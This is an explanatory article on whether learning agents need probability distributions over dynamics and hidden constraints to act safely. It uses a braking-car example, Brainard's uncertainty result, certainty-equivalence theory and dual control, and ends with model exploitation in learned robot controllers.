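# Do learning agents need distributions over dynamics and constraints to act safely?

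## What does it mean for an agent to hold a distribution over dynamics and constraints?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from the consequences of its actions. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character. At each moment it is in some *state*, which for a car might be its position and speed, and it picks an *action*, such as a brake pressure. The *dynamics* describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, and the *reward* is a number that scores each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected total reward. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the next one.

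Some agents learn a policy by trial and error alone, while others also learn a *world model*, which they use to predict the results of their actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. To plan with such a model, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, runs the model forward step by step, adds up the predicted rewards and compares the total with that of other sequences. It usually carries out only the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then plans again.

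A learned model lets an agent predict what a dangerous action would do without taking it. But every learned model is wrong somewhere, and a planner that searches hard for high reward tends to find the places where the model's errors make the predicted reward too high. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call this model exploitation in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, and treat it as the main obstacle to using learned models on real robots.

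An agent can be as uncertain about the limits on acceptable behaviour as it is about the dynamics. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which the agent must learn a function to check. A *hidden constraint* is one that the agent hasn't been told about and must infer. Such constraints are common because it is hard to write down every constraint in an environment, as Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) point out in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*.

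### A car approaching a bend

A small example has both kinds of ignorance in it. A car approaches a bend at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Grip, the largest braking force the tyres can deliver as a fraction of the car's weight, is 0.8 if the road is dry and 0.2 if there is ice. The driver gives ice a probability of 0.1. Somewhere round the bend, out of sight, stands an obstacle that the car must not reach. It is 40 m away with probability 0.8 and 25 m away with probability 0.2, whatever the state of the road. Grip is the unknown part of the dynamics and the obstacle is the hidden constraint. Since the two are independent, their probabilities multiply:

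| Road | Grip | Distance to obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 40 m | 0.72 |
| Dry | 0.8 | 25 m | 0.18 |
| Ice | 0.2 | 40 m | 0.08 |
| Ice | 0.2 | 25 m | 0.02 |

A driver who works from a single best guess plans only for the top row, while one who holds a distribution considers all four rows and their weights. Both must choose when and how hard to brake before finding out which row is true.

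### Reward under a limit

The usual way to write safety into the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function c beside the reward r, for instance a charge of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything random in an episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that both averages refer to the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. The agent can only work out the expected cost under its model. If the model is wrong about the grip, a policy that stays within the limit under the model can exceed it on the real road.

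### One model, one noisy model, many models

In the same work, the dynamics are sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, where f is an unknown function and wₜ is random noise, such as a gust of wind. A *deterministic* model uses one fitted version of f and omits the noise, so it predicts exactly one next state for each state and action.

A *stochastic* model keeps one fitted version of f and adds a description of the noise. Typically it is a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance gives error bands that describe *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome that would remain even for someone who knew the dynamics perfectly. These bands are easily mistaken for uncertainty about the dynamics themselves. The model is still a point estimate, because the network has a single setting of its weights and so represents only one version of how the road responds, noise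 included. Far from the training data, both the mean and the error band can be wrong, and Zidan and colleagues note that a single network tends to be overconfident there.

A *distribution over dynamics* includes many versions of f, each weighted by its probability given the evidence. The spread among them is *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce.

Two agents driving the car can make identical forecasts for the next tenth of a second but different ones for the next few seconds of braking. Suppose both put probability 0.9 on a dry road, where grip is 0.8, and 0.1 on ice, where it is 0.2. The agent with one noisy model draws the grip afresh at every step, as though the road were a fine patchwork of tarmac and ice. Over a few seconds the draws average out near 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so its imagined futures almost never include a long slide on ice. The agent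 with a distribution over dynamics draws the grip once per imagined future and keeps it, so one future in ten is icy throughout. This agent can also learn from a slip, because a slip now is evidence about every later moment on the same road.

A planner can lose this advantage. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a standard procedure that keeps several models but picks one at random for each prediction step, which treats ignorance as if it were noise. In their test on a simple random walk, the predicted paths spread considerably more than the real ones.

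The two words have a history outside machine learning. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin for dice and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) follows the pair from writing on uncertainty in modelling in the 1990s and 2000s into papers on neural networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gave the field its standard introduction. The usual formula measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits or similar units:

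total uncertainty about the outcome = average uncertainty left once the true model is known + information the outcome would carry about which model is true.

The middle term is the aleatoric part and the last term is the epistemic part.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst's model, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to most people but largely a matter of missing knowledge to someone who could measure the coin's motion as it leaves the hand. The phrase "more data can reduce" also needs qualifying, because it matters where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden bit affects outcomes in only one region, while all the training data come from another.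 The learner could gather unlimited data from the second region without learning anything about the bit, but a single observation from the first would reveal it. Similarly, a driver learns far more about the limit of grip from one firm test of the brakes than from an hour of steady driving on a straight road. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would drop the two terms and derive measures of uncertainty from the decision being made and its associated losses. That is reasonable, but the driver still needs to distinguish what a brake test could reveal from what it could not.

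### Updating on evidence

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics (in the car, the grip) and D for the data so far. The agent starts with a *prior* p(θ), its probabilities before the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D | θ) = Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ).

Each candidate θ gains weight in proportion to how probable the observed transitions are under it. The agent predicts the next state s′ by averaging over the candidates using these weights: p(s′ | s, a, D) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

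Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the road being icy, and that tapping the brakes makes the wheels slip with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.05 on a dry road. If the wheels slip, the agent's probability of ice rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. If they don't slip, it falls to about 1%.

The rule for constraints has the same form. Let C be a constraint function, which marks each state and action as acceptable or not, and let D be demonstrations by people or programs that know the limit. Then

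p(C | D) ∝ p(D | C) p(C),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If another car has just driven through and its tracks run past the 25 m mark, the nearer obstacle loses all its probability, provided that the other driver respected the limit. That proviso matters in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this rule with a uniform prior and warns that its method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so a single careless driver can erase a real one. The method also keeps only the most probable set of constraints and discards the rest. Its derivation is Bayesian and its output is a point estimate.

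An agent that made full use of its posterior would also plan for what it might learn. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the standard construction, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which makes the agent's current beliefs part of the state. A plan can then include testing the brakes now because the result will improve a later decision. Solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that the posterior itself is also intractable for neural networks. Working systems therefore rely on approximations, or on families of functions simple enough to allow an exact answer.

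### Two stand-ins for a posterior

A *Gaussian process* belongs to the simple families. It is a distribution over whole functions, such that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′), which the designer chooses, sets how closely the values at two inputs go together, and usually makes nearby inputs behave alike. After observations y with noise variance σ², Bayes' rule has an exact solution at any new input x:

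mean = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K contains the kernel values among the observed inputs, k(x) contains those between x and the observed inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is small near the data and returns to its prior value far away, where a planner should be cautious. The function can be the dynamics or a constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to demonstrations, samples whole candidate constraints from the posterior and uses them to decide which demonstrations to request next. However, the posterior is exact only relative to the chosen kernel, and Frauenknecht and colleagues say that complex systems need models with more capacity than the Gaussian processes used in early work.

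An *ensemble* is the usual substitute where neural networks do the predicting. The designer trains K networks separately on the same task, from different random starting weights and often on resampled copies of the data. Network k predicts a mean μₖ and a variance Vₖ for the next state. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) treats the K predictions as an equally weighted mixture, whose variance splits in two. For a single number such as speed,

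variance = (1/K) Σₖ Vₖ + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first sum is the noise that the networks report, the second is their disagreement, and the disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) takes the analogy with Bayes further. It gives each of N networks a starting weight of 1/N and, after every transition, multiplies the weight by the probability that the network had assigned to what happened. Still, the members are a handful of good fits, and adding more does not repair that: *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles in climate prediction, explains that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior. Young proves something worse, that under some kinds of training the disagreement can shrink to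 zero while the ignorance remains.

### From expected cost to the chance of failure

With a distribution in hand, the agent can work with a limit that many people would find more natural than an average. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that anything goes wrong at all. In the form that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give for a whole episode of T steps, with U the set of unsafe states and δ the tolerated risk, it reads

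P( sₜ ∈ U for at least one t between 0 and T ) ≤ δ.

A chance constraint differs from a limit on expected cost. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Controller A enters U for a single step on 10% of trips, so its expected cost is 0.1. Controller B enters U on 1% of trips but stays there for 50 steps, so its expected cost is 0.5. An expected-cost limit of 0.2 allows A but not B, while a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 allows B but not A. However, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number at δ guarantees the chance constraint, though it requires extra caution. Wachi and colleagues note that most work uses some indirect method like this because the chance constraint is hard to solve directly.

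Neither limit rules out individual accidents. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still produce isolated unsafe actions, and a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 allows one bad trip in twenty. A designer can instead require safety with probability one, but this usually reduces reward.

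The probability in the chance constraint also has to come from somewhere. An agent with a distribution over both unknowns averages over them:

P(violation | D) = Σ p(θ, C | D) × P(violation | θ, C), summed over all pairs of θ and C.

A point-estimate model puts all the weight on one pair. In the car example, nothing is random within a row of the table, so in each row a braking plan either stops the car in time or fails. The plan's risk is the total weight of the rows in which it fails, which under a point-estimate model is always either 0 or 1.

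In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a policy is safe by running it through many episodes and counting the safe ones, without learning a model of the dynamics. They trained policies this way and transferred them without further training to a humanoid robot and to a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. Their guarantee applies to the dynamics that generated the training episodes, and they acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

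Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty an agent must represent to act safely. Some, including Frauenknecht and colleagues, argue that agents need distributions because a planner can't avoid its model's errors without some measure of where the model's predictions are uncertain. Others think one good estimate is enough if the agent keeps measuring and correcting as it acts. Still others use no probabilities and rely on plans that stay safe in the worst case across a set of plausible worlds, or on policies trained in simulations varied enough that the agent has already encountered conditions like ice.

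## When does acting on a single best estimate go wrong?

We can solve the example of the car approaching the bend completely. Tyres with grip μ can slow a car at a rate of up to μg, where g = 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration of gravity. A car braking as hard as it can from speed v therefore stops after v²/(2μg) metres. We assume that the driver reacts instantly and measure the distances of 40 m and 25 m from the point where braking begins.

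A driver with one best guess might use the averages. The mean grip is 0.74 and the mean distance to the obstacle is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37 m. From 20 m/s the predicted stop takes 27.6 m, which leaves more than 9 m to spare. Another driver might plan for the most probable case, a dry road with the obstacle at 40 m, and predict a stop after 25.5 m. Both would conclude that 20 m/s is safe. The four possible cases look like this:

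| Case | Probability | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed at the obstacle | Highest speed that stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 40 m | 0.72 | 25.5 m | stops before it | 25.1 m/s |
| Dry, 25 m | 0.18 | 25.5 m | 2.8 m/s | 19.8 m/s |
| Ice, 40 m | 0.08 | 101.9 m | 15.6 m/s | 12.5 m/s |
| Ice, 25 m | 0.02 | 101.9 m | 17.4 m/s | 9.9 m/s |

The car hits the obstacle in every case but the top one, so the true collision probability is 28%.

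Part of the error comes from averaging the grip before calculating the stopping distance. Halving the grip doubles the stopping distance, so a small chance of ice raises the average stopping distance to 0.9 × 25.5 + 0.1 × 101.9 = 33.1 m, compared with the 27.6 m predicted from the average grip. But 33.1 m is still less than the average distance to the obstacle, 37 m, so correcting this error alone would not predict a collision. A collision depends on the stopping distance and the obstacle distance in the same case, and comparing their averages ignores how they are paired.

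A driver who keeps all four cases can read the answer off the last column. Up to 9.9 m/s the car stops in every case. Above that it fails on ice with the near obstacle, above 12.5 m/s it fails on ice altogether, and above 19.8 m/s it also fails on a dry road with the near obstacle. The highest permissible speed therefore depends on how much risk the driver tolerates:

| Tolerated collision risk | Highest speed | Actual risk at that speed |
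|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 m/s | 10% |
| 5% | 12.5 m/s | 2% |
| 1% | 9.9 m/s | 0% |

Slowing from 20 to 19.8 m/s cuts the risk of a collision from 28% to 10%, although neither single-guess driver would see a reason to do it. Most of the collisions this avoids would have been at walking pace. The remaining collisions happen on ice at 15 m/s or more, so a driver who cares about injuries as well as damage to the car would slow down much further.

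### What a test of the brakes is worth

Suppose the driver can test the brakes on the straight before the bend, and the test reveals for certain whether the road is icy. If the road is dry, only the two dry cases remain, and the speed that is safe in every remaining case rises from 9.9 to 19.8 m/s. If there is ice, it stays at 9.9 m/s. The risk-free speed then averages 0.9 × 19.8 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 18.8 m/s over the two results. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from learning something before choosing, here 8.9 m/s, the *value of information*.

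An unreliable test still helps. In the Bayes' rule example, with a tolerated risk of 5%, the driver's speed limit is 12.5 m/s without the brake tap. If the driver taps the brakes and the wheels grip, ice becomes unlikely enough that the limit rises to 19.8 m/s. If they slip, it falls to 9.9 m/s. The average limit with the test, weighted by the probability of each result, is 18.5 m/s. A driver who treats the grip estimate of 0.74 as certain has no use for the test, because neither result would change that estimate.

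### When the best estimate is enough

In a large class of problems, the spread of the distribution does not affect which action is best. Acting on the best estimate as if it were true is called *certainty equivalence*, and in these problems it is optimal.

In the simplest case an agent wants to bring a state x to zero. It chooses an action u, the next state is x + bu + w, and the cost is the square of the next state. The agent knows b, the effect of a unit of action. The noise w has mean w̄ and variance σ². The expected cost is

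E[(x + bu + w)²] = (x + bu + w̄)² + σ².

The action appears only in the first term, so the best choice is u = −(x + w̄)/b whatever the variance, though more noise makes the result worse. Bricker derives the same rule in *QCLD Intro*, a set of notes on production planning, where the state includes a factory's inventory and workforce size.

Herbert Simon extended the result to decisions over many periods in 1956, and Theil (1957) gave a more general version in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. Theil showed that, under certain conditions, the best action in the first period is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The theorem covers only that first action, and later actions can still respond to whatever happens in between. Theil later described the procedure in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* as first solving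 the problem as though nothing were uncertain, then putting the expected values into the answer.

The reason it works over many periods is that squared costs stay squared as one works backwards from the end. Suppose the best achievable future cost from state x has the form Px² + d, for some numbers P and d. With noise of mean zero and a known coefficient a on the present state, the expected future cost of an action is

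E[P(ax + bu + w)² + d] = P(ax + bu)² + Pσ² + d.

The noise again adds a constant that the action cannot change. The best action is a fixed multiple of x, and the best cost one period earlier has the same form with a different P and d. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically with a = 0.9, b = 1, equal weights on squared states and squared actions, and a discount factor of 0.95. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best action stays at about −0.52x, while the constant part of the cost rises from 0 to about 250.

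The conditions are strict. The dynamics must be linear, the cost quadratic, and the noise additive, meaning that it shifts the next state by an amount that doesn't depend on the action. The agent must also know the coefficients a and b. The car example fails most of these conditions. Grip multiplies the effect of the brakes, and a collision is a sudden loss, which a smooth quadratic cost can't describe. Neural-network dynamics models are also nonlinear.

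A limit on the state is enough to break the result even if everything else holds. Let the next state be x + u + w, where w follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the agent have to keep the next state below L with probability at least 95%. It must then choose u so that

x + u ≤ L − 1.645σ.

If the limit binds, the best action depends directly on σ. An agent that planned with w = 0 could go right up to L and would then cross it half the time. Under the classical theorem, randomness doesn't matter when the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, but penalties for crossing a safety limit usually don't grow that way.

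### When the effect of the action is uncertain

*Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) gives the most influential counterexample, which keeps the linear dynamics and squared cost and makes only the effect of the action uncertain. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates doesn't know exactly how far spending will fall, and a bigger rise makes the result harder to predict.

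Let the next state be x + bu, where the agent knows only that b has mean m and variance s². The expected cost is now

E[(x + bu)²] = (x + mu)² + s²u².

The new term s²u² grows with the action, because the agent multiplies its own ignorance by u. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives m(x + mu) + s²u = 0, and so

u = −mx / (m² + s²), at an expected cost of s²x² / (m² + s²).

Certainty equivalence replaces b with m and gives u = −x/m, which brings the predicted next state to zero, but its true expected cost is s²x²/m². With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the cautious action is −0.8x, with an expected cost of 0.20x², while the certainty-equivalent action is −x, with an expected cost of 0.25x². Doing nothing has a cost of x², so acting on the best estimate is worse than doing nothing when s exceeds m. With m = 1 and s = 2, the certainty-equivalent action has an expected cost of 4x², compared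 with 0.8x² for the cautious action.

The cautious action is the certainty-equivalent one divided by 1 + (s/m)², so a larger s/m means holding back more. *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (Batini, Martin and Salmon, Bank of England, 1999) derives the same correction for a central bank with an inflation target. The central bank gives up some accuracy on average for a smaller chance of missing the target by a long way. It corrects only part of a shock at once and has to act again in the next period, so its interest rate changes are smaller and more drawn out.

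Brainard also found that an agent with one target should generally use every instrument it has. Suppose a vehicle has two independent brakes, each with m = 1 and s = 0.5. An agent with point estimates expects any split that adds up to −x to hit the target exactly. An agent that accounts for the variance does best by applying −4x/9 with each brake, which gives an expected squared error of 0.11x², compared with 0.20x² for one brake alone. Using both is better because the errors of independent brakes partly cancel.

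Uncertainty can call for a larger or smaller action, depending on which parameter is uncertain. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, adds a second unknown to Brainard's model, the fraction of a disturbance that carries over into the next period (persistence). The paper compares policies over 1,000 random draws of the unknown parameters. The best response was weaker than the one computed from the mean values when only the effect of policy was uncertain, and stronger when only persistence was uncertain.

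A two-period version shows why. A disturbance of size 1 has just hit, and its persistence is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses a single push c against it and then leaves the system alone. The loss is the sum of the squared states over the next two periods. If persistence is 0, the states are −c and 0, and the loss is c². If persistence is 1, both states are 1 − c, and the loss is 2(1 − c)². The expected loss is smallest at c = 2/3, where it is 0.33. An agent that plans with the mean persistence of 0.5 chooses c = 1/2, for an expected loss of 0.375. The larger push is better because the error from pushing too hard when persistence is 0 lasts one period, while the error from pushing too little when persistence is 1 lasts both.

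So the distribution can change the direction of the correction as well as its size. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, notes that substantial work since Brainard has shown that holding back is not always the right response. In the Australian model, whether to hold back depends on which parameter is more uncertain, and when both are uncertain, answering that question required estimating the model.

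### How accurate an estimate has to be

An agent with plenty of data has little reason to worry about the spread. In Brainard's problem, an agent with s/m = 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.01x² under certainty equivalence, and caution would reduce that loss by only about 0.0001x². As the estimate improves, the loss falls with the square of s/m, while the benefit of keeping a distribution falls with the fourth power.

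Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove a related result for a much larger class of problems. The dynamics are

sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,

where the state and action can have many components, A and B are matrices that the agent must estimate, and the noise is additive. The agent knows the quadratic cost and minimises its average over an unlimited time. It fits the two matrices to data, solves the problem as if they were exact, and uses the resulting rule on the real system. Let ε be an upper bound on the error in both matrices. Once ε is small enough, the extra cost compared with the best possible rule satisfies

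extra cost ≤ C ε²,

where C depends on the system. Halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

The extra cost grows with the square of the error because the average cost varies smoothly with the control rule and is lowest at the optimal rule. Near that minimum, a small change in the rule raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the change. An error of ε in the matrices changes the rule by an amount proportional to ε, so it raises the cost by an amount proportional to ε². Since the error in an estimate from N observations typically shrinks like 1/√N, the extra cost shrinks like 1/N.

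An earlier method by Dean and colleagues designs the control rule to withstand any model error up to ε. The bound on its extra cost is proportional to ε, so it shrinks much more slowly than the bound for certainty equivalence as estimates improve. When estimates are good, ignoring the model error can therefore give better average performance than guarding against it. But Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence is guaranteed to keep the system stable only if ε is much smaller than the robust method requires, and they conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

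A one-dimensional system shows what losing stability means. Let each new state be x + bu, where x is the current state and u is the action, and let an agent with an estimate b̂ of b repeatedly choose u = −x/b̂. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − b/b̂. If b is 10% larger than b̂, the state changes sign and shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. If b is more than twice b̂, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the state swings more widely at each step. A cautious agent that makes 80% of the correction stays stable until b is 2.5 times b̂, but it converges more slowly when the estimate is right.

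No estimation error is small enough to be harmless in every system. Mania and colleagues give the example of an action whose tiny effect the agent estimates as zero. The error can be arbitrarily small, yet no rule can stabilise the estimated system. Their main bound also requires that some sequence of actions can move the system from any state to any other, and that the objective penalises every component of the state and action. The bound includes the fifteenth power of a measure of the matrices' size, although they say a less compact formula would be tighter. They prove a similar result for agents that see only noisy measurements of the state.

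These results support planning with a good point estimate near a well-understood operating point, such as when a robot arm makes small corrections. But they concern average cost, not the probability of crossing a limit. In the car example, an arbitrarily small error matters if the planned speed is exactly where the risk jumps. If the obstacle is 25 m away and the driver estimates 25.1 m, a car driven at the highest speed that lets it stop within the estimated distance will hit the obstacle, though gently.

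### Actions that also gather information

In Brainard's problem, the agent acts once. If it will act again, its first action also affects what it knows when it chooses the second. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the term *dual control* for this double role of steering a system and learning about it, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) contains a general algorithm for finding the best strategy. *Caution and probing in stochastic control* (Jacobs and Patchell, 1972) uses "caution" for the part of an action that allows for present ignorance and "probing" for the part that reduces future ignorance.

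Caution and gathering information often conflict. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of teaching slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, describes a fundamental paradox in which good control needs small signals but good estimation needs large ones. A driver who is unsure of the road's grip would like to brake gently, but gentle braking reveals little about the grip. At the last step, the agent has reason only to be cautious, because no later decision could benefit from the information.

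Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked through a two-step example with numbers. The state starts at zero and follows

next state = ax + bu + c + noise,

where c is a constant push away from zero and b is unknown with variance 0.5. The cost is half the weighted sum of squared states and squared actions. In six of their seven cases both states count, and in the seventh only the last one does. They estimated the costs over 10,000 simulated runs for each case and searched for the best first action. Three of the cases show the range of results:

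| Prior knowledge of b and cost | First action, certainty equivalence | First action, optimum | Cost, certainty equivalence | Cost, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.5, both states count | 5.30 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.50 |
| Mean 0, both states count | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| Mean −0.5, only the last state counts | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.656 | 0.605 |

The top row shows Brainard's caution, with the best first action less than half the certainty-equivalent one. In the bottom row the first state isn't penalized, so the agent can experiment, and its best action is two and a half times larger.

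The middle row shows that a distribution is not enough by itself. The agent has no idea whether pushing will move the state up or down. Its best estimate of b is zero (m = 0), so certainty equivalence and Brainard's formula both give no action. Without acting, the agent learns nothing about b and faces the same problem at the second step. Bar-Shalom and Tse tried three other methods that take the variance of b into account, and all of them also chose zero, at the same cost of 24.10. The optimal agent pushes by 1.67 without knowing which way the state will go. Observing the result cuts the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06 by Bayes' rule, so the agent can choose its second action with a better estimate of b. The total cost falls by 27%.

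Still, the example favours probing, and Bar-Shalom and Tse don't claim that probing is better in general. The cost of their approximate dual controller was 18.70 in the middle case, well below 24.10, but 0.681 in the table's last case, higher than that of plain certainty equivalence. They point out that in most cases the agent learned about b by accident, since any non-zero action reveals something. As with the Bayes-adaptive decision process, the exact solution can also be found for only a few problems.

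A well-known 1974 theorem, also by Bar-Shalom and Tse, related the optimality of certainty equivalence to the absence of a dual effect, meaning that the agent's actions can't change how uncertain it will be. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence, and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) gives a counterexample to the theorem and reports a subtle error in the original proof. The connection is a useful guide, but it is less exact than engineers had assumed for decades.

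An agent can also explore without planning its experiments. Mania and colleagues analyse one that acts on its current best estimate, adds random noise to its actions, and refits the model as data arrive. More noise improves the estimates but worsens control in the meantime. If the noise has variance v over T steps, the total extra cost scales roughly as 1/v + Tv. That sum is smallest when v is about 1/√T, which makes the extra cost grow like √T. Certainty equivalence with random exploration is therefore close to optimal in the long run here, without any distribution over the dynamics. But random exploration can be unsafe. Noise on a car's brakes that is harmless on an empty straight is dangerous at the limit of the available grip, and an agent needs some idea of how uncertain its model is to tell when an experiment is safe.

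### Would a safety margin do just as well?

Engineers rarely act on a bare estimate. They usually add a safety margin, so the comparison so far, with a driver who adds none, is arguably unfair. For any speed that the four-case calculation recommends, some margin would make the single-guess driver choose the same speed. The driver can plan with the mean grip and the mean distance, and require that the predicted stopping distance multiplied by a safety factor fit within 37 m. A factor of 1.37 gives 19.8 m/s, 3.4 gives 12.5 m/s and 5.5 gives 9.9 m/s.

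In some problems, adding a safety margin to the best estimate is enough. With normally distributed additive noise and a 5% limit on the chance of violating a constraint, the best plan is to act on the best estimate plus a margin of 1.645σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But it is difficult to choose the size of the margin without knowing the distribution.

Suppose the driver settles on the factor of 5.5, which is safe in all four cases, and moves to another region. The chance of ice is still 0.1, but grip on ice is only 0.1, and grip on dry roads is slightly better at 0.81. The mean grip is still 0.74, so the driver chooses the same speed of 9.9 m/s. At that speed the car cannot stop in time on ice, even for the far obstacle, and the collision probability rises from zero to 10%. On a third road, the grip is certain to be 0.74 and the obstacle is certain to be at 37 m. The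 driver could safely go 23.2 m/s, but the same factor still limits the car to 9.9 m/s, with no gain in safety.

Planning with the standard deviation as well as the best estimate can also fail. In the original example, the standard deviation is 0.18 for grip and 6 m for distance. A driver who wants a 5% risk might use the bell-curve rule and plan for each quantity to be 1.645 standard deviations worse than its mean, which gives a grip of 0.44 and a distance of 27.1 m. The resulting speed is 15.4 m/s. At that speed the car fails whenever there is ice, so the true risk is 10%, twice the target. For a 1% target, the same rule gives 12.1 m/s and a true risk of 2%. No road in the example has a grip of 0.44, because the distribution has two separate peaks and the rule is meant for distributions with one.

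The size of a possible loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose a driver values each extra metre per second at one unit and a collision at a loss of L units. The speed with the best expected result is 19.8 m/s if L is 50, 12.5 m/s if L is 100, and 9.9 m/s if L is 200. The right safety factor quadruples from the first case to the last, although the road is the same. In Brainard's problem, likewise, cutting every action by 20% is right only when s is half of m. The right cut is 1% when s is a tenth of m and 80% when s is twice m. When the unknown is how persistent a disturbance is, holding back changes the action in the wrong direction.

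A margin can still be a sensible way to use a distribution. An engineer can do the calculation once, for conditions like those the car will meet, and give the controller a single number. If any choice of probabilities would be hard to defend, a designer can choose the margin to cover the worst plausible case, as worst-case control does systematically. The agent on the road then needs no distribution, so long as conditions stay close to those behind the number. But a fixed margin gives the agent no way to use the result of a brake test. If the wheels grip, a driver with four weighted cases can drop two of them and double the safe speed, while a driver with a safety factor of 5.5 needs a rule for how far to reduce that factor. And in the example where the best estimate of b is zero, a margin that only scales the action down leaves the action at zero, so the agent never makes the one push from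 which it could learn what its actions do.

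## Does a distribution over dynamics make learned controllers better?

In Brainard's problem, a formula gives the loss caused by the agent's ignorance. No such formula exists for an agent that learns to walk, because its model is a neural network with many thousands of weights and its plans run over dozens of steps. Researchers therefore compare models by experiment. They give different models to the same learning method, run it on simulated robots and record the reward. Most of these experiments use MuJoCo, a simulator of rigid bodies and their contacts. A fall in the simulator only reduces the agent's reward, so the experiments measure performance, and safety only indirectly.

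### How a planner exploits its model

The main argument for distributions here is model exploitation, which can arise even when a model's errors average out to zero. Suppose a robot knows one plan well, with a true and predicted reward of 10. It also considers 1,000 unfamiliar plans, each with a true reward of 8. The model's predictions for these plans have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 3.2 on average, so the best-looking unfamiliar plan appears to be worth about 11.2. The planner picks it and gets 8. A more thorough search makes the problem worse. With only ten unfamiliar plans, the largest error would average about 1.5, and the planner would usually choose the familiar plan.

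*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) reports two cases of a planner exploiting errors in a learned model. In one, the planner found a sequence of actions that the model predicted would let a humanoid float in mid-air. In the other, where a robot has to catch a ball on a string in a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between ball and cup well enough along ordinary trajectories, but the planner found action sequences for which those predictions were wrong.

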